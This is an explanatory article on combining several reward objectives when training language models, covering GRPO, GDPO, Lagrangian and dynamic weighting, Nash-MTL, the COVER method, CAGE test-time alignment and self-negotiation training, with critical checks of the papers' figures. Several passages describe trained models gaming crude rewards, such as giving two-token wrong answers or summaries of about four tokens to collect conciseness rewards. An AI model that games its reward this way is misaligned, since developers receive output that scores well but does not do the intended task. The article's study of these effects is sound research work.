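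*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) is a common training algorithm. The model writes a group of perhaps eight answers to the same prompt. The algorithm takes each answer's total reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

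Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on maths problems with three rewards of 0 or 1, for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Their accuracy-focused setting weighted them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Even then, a correct answer that is long and muddled scores the same 0.5 as a wrong answer that is short and clear.

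### Normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO discards information when it normalises only the total reward. Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can earn two rewards of 0 or 1. If the first answer earns neither reward and the second earns one, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second earns both, the advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71, even though its total reward has doubled.

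The GDPO method normalises each reward within the group before adding them up using the developers' weights. An answer that earns both rewards then has an advantage of 1.41. GDPO also normalises the advantages across the whole batch of prompts, which keeps them from growing as developers add more rewards.

In another, less convincing example from Liu and colleagues, two of three answers earn the first reward and the remaining answer earns the second, so every total is 1 and GRPO provides no learning signal. They write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here. It does for each reward separately, but with equal weights the two sets of advantages are exact opposites and cancel when added.

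GDPO applies the variance normalisation discussed earlier to each group of answers, so the effective weights again depend on the alternatives. If four of eight answers are correct, the standard deviation of the accuracy reward is about 0.53. If only one is correct, it is about 0.35, so accuracy counts about 1.5 times as much in that group. This may help the model learn from rare successes, but the developers are no longer training it on exactly the weighted sum they wrote down.

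In the tests, GDPO did better than GRPO. Over five runs training a small Qwen2.5 model to use software tools, it scored higher on both correctness and format. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, it raised accuracy by up to 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for another, while keeping more answers short. With GRPO, the correctness reward in the maths task began to fall after about 400 training steps. Other researchers have started to use GDPO. For example, *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a model to search for information.

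Liu and colleagues also found that raising an objective's weight does not always make the model prioritize it. If another objective is much easier, the model may keep improving on that one instead. They address this by making the easy reward conditional on the hard one, so an answer could, for example, earn the conciseness reward only if it is correct. Models trained this way did better on the priority objective than models trained only with larger weights. However, the condition changes the goal, because a short wrong answer is now worth no more than a long wrong one.

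### Adjusting the weights during training

The Lagrangian method lets developers set targets instead of weights. They choose a main objective, such as accuracy, and a minimum for each of the others, such as 0.85 for conciseness. Each minimum has a multiplier λ, which starts at zero. In the version that Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, adapted to language models, the algorithm updates the multiplier after each batch:

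new λ = the larger of 0 and λ + η(c − r),

where c is the target, r is the batch's average reward and η is a step size. If conciseness averages 0.60 and η is 0.1, λ rises by 0.025. The model then trains on the accuracy advantage plus λ times the conciseness advantage. If conciseness exceeds its target, λ falls again. When the multipliers settle down, they are the weights of an ordinary weighted sum, which the algorithm has found for itself.

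Lu and colleagues give two reasons for changing weights during training. First, under fixed weights, an objective that the model masters early keeps its full weight, which wastes effort. Second, they argue that fixed weights can't reach the dented parts of a frontier. However, choosing at random between two trained models would fill any dent in the expected rewards. Training adjusts the parameters of a single network, and it may not find parameters that behave like such a mixture. This limitation comes from the search for a good policy rather than from using a weighted sum as the goal.

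One of their methods keeps the developers' weights but multiplies the total reward by a factor that depends on how far the model's latest results extend the frontier found so far. The factor is 0.5 if they don't extend it and approaches 2 for a large extension. The method measures the extension by *hypervolume*, the size of the region of results that at least one known result matches or beats, starting from a fixed reference point.

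With the training algorithm REINFORCE and accuracy-focused weights, this method raised average accuracy from 0.789 to 0.805, and answers became slightly shorter and clearer. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 0.798 to 0.788. The multiplier is the same for every answer in a batch, so it changes only how strongly the model learns from that batch, not the balance between objectives. Under standard GRPO it should have no effect at all, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. The differences of one or two points that Lu and colleagues report for GRPO may therefore be due to chance, unless their implementation left out that division.

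Their other method applies when nobody has specified preferences. It uses gradients to estimate how much learning each objective contributes to overall improvement, and shifts the weights accordingly. *SAW* (2026) proposes an adjustment that needs less computation, based on how far the model has progressed on each reward. It argues that once the model has nearly mastered an objective, the remaining variation in that reward is mostly noise, and that GDPO does not solve this problem. The earlier arithmetic supports this argument, since if seven of eight answers have the right format, GDPO divides by the small standard deviation of 0.35 and magnifies the single failure.

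### Bargaining over gradients

In *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022) apply the Nash bargaining solution to training. Their method, Nash-MTL, treats each task as a bargainer over how to change the model's parameters. Each task has a gradient gᵢ, which points in the direction that improves the task fastest and is longer when that improvement is faster. If training changes the parameters by a small step Δ, task i gains about gᵢ·Δ, where the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. If there is no agreement, the parameters don't change, so every task gains zero.

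The Nash solution is the step that maximises the product of these gains, subject to a limit on its length. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the gains' logarithms, and that sum rises fastest in the direction

g₁/(g₁·Δ) + g₂/(g₂·Δ) + … .

At the best step, this direction must be the same as that of Δ. Otherwise, turning the step slightly would raise the product without making the step longer. So, apart from its overall length,

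Δ = α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + …, with αᵢ = 1/(gᵢ·Δ).

Each task's weight is one divided by its gain, as in any Nash bargain. Substituting the formula for Δ into the formula for the weights gives the condition

αᵢ × (α₁ gᵢ·g₁ + α₂ gᵢ·g₂ + …) = 1 for every task i.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining*, use the same condition to merge specialised parts of a model. They note that if the gradients are at right angles, each weight is one divided by the gradient's length. If two such gradients have lengths 10 and 1, a plain sum moves the parameters ten times as far along the first as along the second. Nash-MTL weights them 0.1 and 1, so the parameters move equally far along both. Multiplying one task's reward by ten therefore doesn't change the step.

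Nash-MTL solves a new bargaining problem at every training step, like the robot that bargained afresh each morning. It doesn't account for how much each task has already gained, and no fixed set of weights describes its objective. It also has to calculate a separate gradient for every task, which takes a lot of computation for a large model.

### Nine methods compared

Lu and Jiang tested nine ways of combining rewards, in what they believe is the first systematic comparison for language models. Five combine the rewards themselves and four combine the gradients.

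| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Linear | Adds the rewards with fixed, equal weights |
| Lagrangian | Raises the weight of any objective that is below its target |
| Smooth Tchebycheff | Gives more weight to objectives far from the best value seen so far |
| Dynamic | Adjusts the weights during training, as Lu and colleagues proposed |
| PAMA | Chooses weights that make the combined update as small as possible, working from the rewards |
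| MGDA | Does the same with the gradients, to find a step that improves every objective |
| GradNorm | Balances the sizes of the gradients according to how fast each objective is improving |
| Nash-MTL | Maximises the product of the objectives' gains at each step |
| FAMO | Shifts weight towards the objectives that have improved least |

The main test used MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. An answer counted as clear if it showed its steps and marked its final result, and as concise if it was shorter than the average of all earlier answers in that training run. Lu and Jiang define *cross-objective interference* as a fall in one objective from its peak, by more than both the noise and 15% of its range, while another improves.

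On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, eight of the nine methods lost accuracy after an early peak while answers became shorter and clearer. The ninth, PAMA, never learned the task. On the slightly larger and newer Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only linear weighting caused interference, PAMA failed again, and the other seven methods improved all three objectives. These runs used REINFORCE. When Lu and Jiang repeated them with GRPO, nearly all the interference was again on the Qwen2.5 models, but linear weighting no longer caused any on Qwen3.

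The problem also occurred in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Base, whose accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 0.67 to 0.51. On Qwen3-8B-Base, however, accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.80. Other tasks were affected too. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as the programs shrank from 73 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 19. On XSum, a summarisation task, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4 and left out most of what they should have covered.

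To check whether training was simply unstable, Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each objective alone. Its final accuracy was 0.535 when it was trained only for accuracy and 0.359 when it was trained on all three objectives with equal weights. When trained only for conciseness, it gave two-token answers and got every problem wrong. Most of the loss of accuracy therefore came from combining the objectives. But the objectives' gradients rarely pointed in opposite directions, so methods designed to correct such conflicts had little to correct.

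### Why a higher total can mean a lower reward

Lu and Jiang explain part of this with a *covariance law*. In a simplified training step, the model multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(ηs), where s is the answer's total score and η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For a small step, the expected value of objective m changes by about

η × Cov(rₘ, s),

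where rₘ is the reward for objective m. The covariance is positive if answers with high totals also tend to have high values of rₘ. If it is negative, training on the total makes objective m worse.

Suppose a model gives only two answers to a problem, each with a probability of 50%. One is correct but long and muddled, and the other is wrong but short and clear. With equal weights on accuracy, conciseness and clarity, the correct answer scores 1/3 and the wrong one scores 2/3. The covariance between accuracy and the total is

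0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0) × (1/3 − 2/3) = −1/12.

With η = 0.3, the law predicts that accuracy will fall from 50% to 47.5% in one step and to below 5% after 30 steps.

In this case the model's behavior is what the weights reward. A third answer that is correct, short and clear would score 1. If its initial probability is only 0.1%, accuracy still falls at first, to about 8% after 31 steps. But this answer's probability grows fastest, so accuracy returns to about 50% after 62 steps and reaches 98% after 100. This assumes that every step considers all possible answers. Real training uses only a few sampled answers to each prompt, and if the best answer never appears among them, the model will end up giving the short wrong one.

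Lu and Jiang's analysis of where training converges suggests that it can stall if the model initially gives the best answer little probability, if that answer's total score is low, or if the learning signals from its individual tokens cancel out. This may be why the same method works on one model and fails on another, but the explanation is untested because they found that the relevant quantities would take too much computation to calculate for modern models.

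The evidence for the covariance law is mixed. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total reward on 42% of prompts and ended 0.04 below its starting value. But on MATH-500, accuracy almost never had a negative covariance and still fell from its peak. The law describes one small training step and can't reliably predict the result of hundreds of them.

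### Correcting the training or changing the goal?

Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, starts with linear weights and tracks a version of this covariance for each objective. When the recent average for an objective falls below a chosen target, COVER raises that objective's weight in proportion to the shortfall. It never lowers a weight, although raising one reduces the others' share of the total.

| Task and main objective | Drop from peak (linear → COVER) | Final value (linear → COVER) | Final conciseness (linear → COVER) |
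|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, accuracy | 0.149 → 0.101 | 0.358 → 0.435 | 0.959 → 0.859 |
| MBPP, pass rate | 0.141 → 0.090 | 0.424 → 0.475 | 0.864 → 0.720 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 0.052 → 0.080 | 0.848 → 0.830 | 0.884 → 0.932 |
| XSum, coverage | 0.187 → 0.193 | 0.054 → 0.053 | 0.944 → 0.961 |

The MATH-500 figures come from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base with the highest target tested, which raised accuracy's share of the weight from 33% to 74%. Targets of 0.15 or less made no clear difference. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, linear weighting already worked, and COVER did about as well. On XSum, COVER reacted too slowly to prevent the collapse.

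Weights can define the goal, by setting how much accuracy is worth a given loss of conciseness, and they can also steer training towards it. An efficient policy maximises some weighted sum, but training with those weights may never find that policy. Changing the weights during training can therefore help reach the original goal, provided that developers still judge the result by the original weights.

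By that test, much of COVER's effect came from changing the goal. On MBPP it gained 0.051 in pass rate and lost 0.144 in conciseness, so the result was worse under the equal weights it started with. On MATH-500 it gained 0.077 in accuracy and lost 0.100 in conciseness. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER protects one objective at the expense of another and does not produce a Pareto improvement. Developers may well prefer the more accurate model, but in that case equal weights did not reflect their preferences.

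The IFEval results include a better example of training that did not achieve the best result by its own weights. The three rewards were for helpfulness, following the instructions and conciseness. Training with equal weights produced scores of 0.715, 0.693 and 0.904, a total of 2.31. Training with fixed weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 produced 0.993, 0.612 and 0.957, a total of 2.56. Because the second total is higher, a developer who cared equally about all three rewards should have trained with the unequal weights.

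This example depends on crude rewards. "Helpfulness" was the number of words, up to 150, and the conciseness rule compared answers only with earlier ones from the same run, so a model that had always written long answers could still count as concise. The rewards for MATH-500 have a similar flaw, because they always favour answers shorter than the running average, however short that average becomes.

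COVER's benefits are also uncertain at larger scale. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, COVER both reliably reduced the drop in accuracy and finished above linear weighting with only one of the four targets tested. Most of the COVER experiments used models with under 2 billion parameters and at most three runs per setting. Lu and Jiang both also worked on the earlier dynamic-weighting paper, so an independent replication would be valuable.

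### Combining objectives when the model answers

Developers can leave the language model unchanged and combine the objectives each time it writes an answer. Users can then choose their own weights without retraining. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model from economics in which several parties pay the same agent to act in their interests.

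Their method, CAGE, considers the model's 50 most likely next tokens. A reward model for each objective scores these tokens, and the algorithm treats each objective as a party that can offer a payment for each one. A payment can't be negative or exceed the token's score multiplied by the user's weight for that objective. The model then chooses token i with a probability proportional to

π₀(i) × e^(Yᵢ/τ),

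where π₀(i) is its original probability, Yᵢ is the total payment offered for that token and τ controls how strongly the model resists change. With τ = 0.1, a payment of 0.2 multiplies the token's odds against an unpaid token by about 7.4.

A party's payoff is the value it places on the chosen token, minus what it pays. It therefore gains by offering as little as it can, especially if another party is already paying for the same token. The algorithm finds each party's best offers while holding the others' fixed, and repeats this until the offers stop changing. Chen and colleagues prove that only one set of token probabilities is an equilibrium.

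Another of their theorems shows that the game's equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of the rewards, with the user's fixed weights, minus two penalties. One penalises moving away from the original model, and the other penalises making any candidate token much less likely than before. Both grow with the number of objectives. So although they present the game as an alternative to reducing all the objectives to a single score, it still maximises a weighted sum while discouraging large changes to the model.

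In a test of trading off helpfulness against harmlessness, using Alpaca-7B and 1,000 prompts, CAGE achieved a hypervolume of 261, compared with 114 for the best alternative. This is an increase of 129%, not the more than 200% that Chen and colleagues report. The same two reward models supplied the rewards and judged the answers, so the result may partly reflect how well CAGE satisfies those models. In another test, with humour as a third objective, CAGE's hypervolume was only slightly higher than the alternative's (7.26 compared with 7.17), and CAGE did worse when trading off harmlessness against humour.

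### Training by negotiation

Anantaprayoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to resolve conflicts by negotiating with a copy of itself. They used 25 pairs of opposing personas, such as one that wants to cut costs and one that wants the highest quality. The two copies had up to seven rounds to reach an agreement, and only one of them learned from each negotiation. GPT-4o-mini scored the final proposal from 0 to 5 for *Collective Agency*, a standard that covers knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. A failure to agree scored 0. Training adjusted the conversation that led to the proposal, not the wording of the proposal.

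The share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. In comparisons judged by GPT-5.2, with some randomness in the models' word choice, the trained model's resolutions beat the original model's 63% of the time. They beat those of a model trained for the same standard, Collective Agency, but without negotiation 73% of the time. That model was worse at resolving conflicts than the original, but it met the standard better than the negotiation-trained model on open-ended questions that involved no negotiation.

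Anantaprayoon and colleagues did not test the effect of negotiation separately from that of the dilemmas or the opposing personas, so it is unclear how much the negotiation contributed. They also note that quicker agreement may mean a premature compromise. The reward combines the two sides' aims only indirectly, because it scores the final proposal by a single standard without measuring how well it serves either persona. The model could therefore score highly by giving up something that one side cared about and the other would gladly have conceded.
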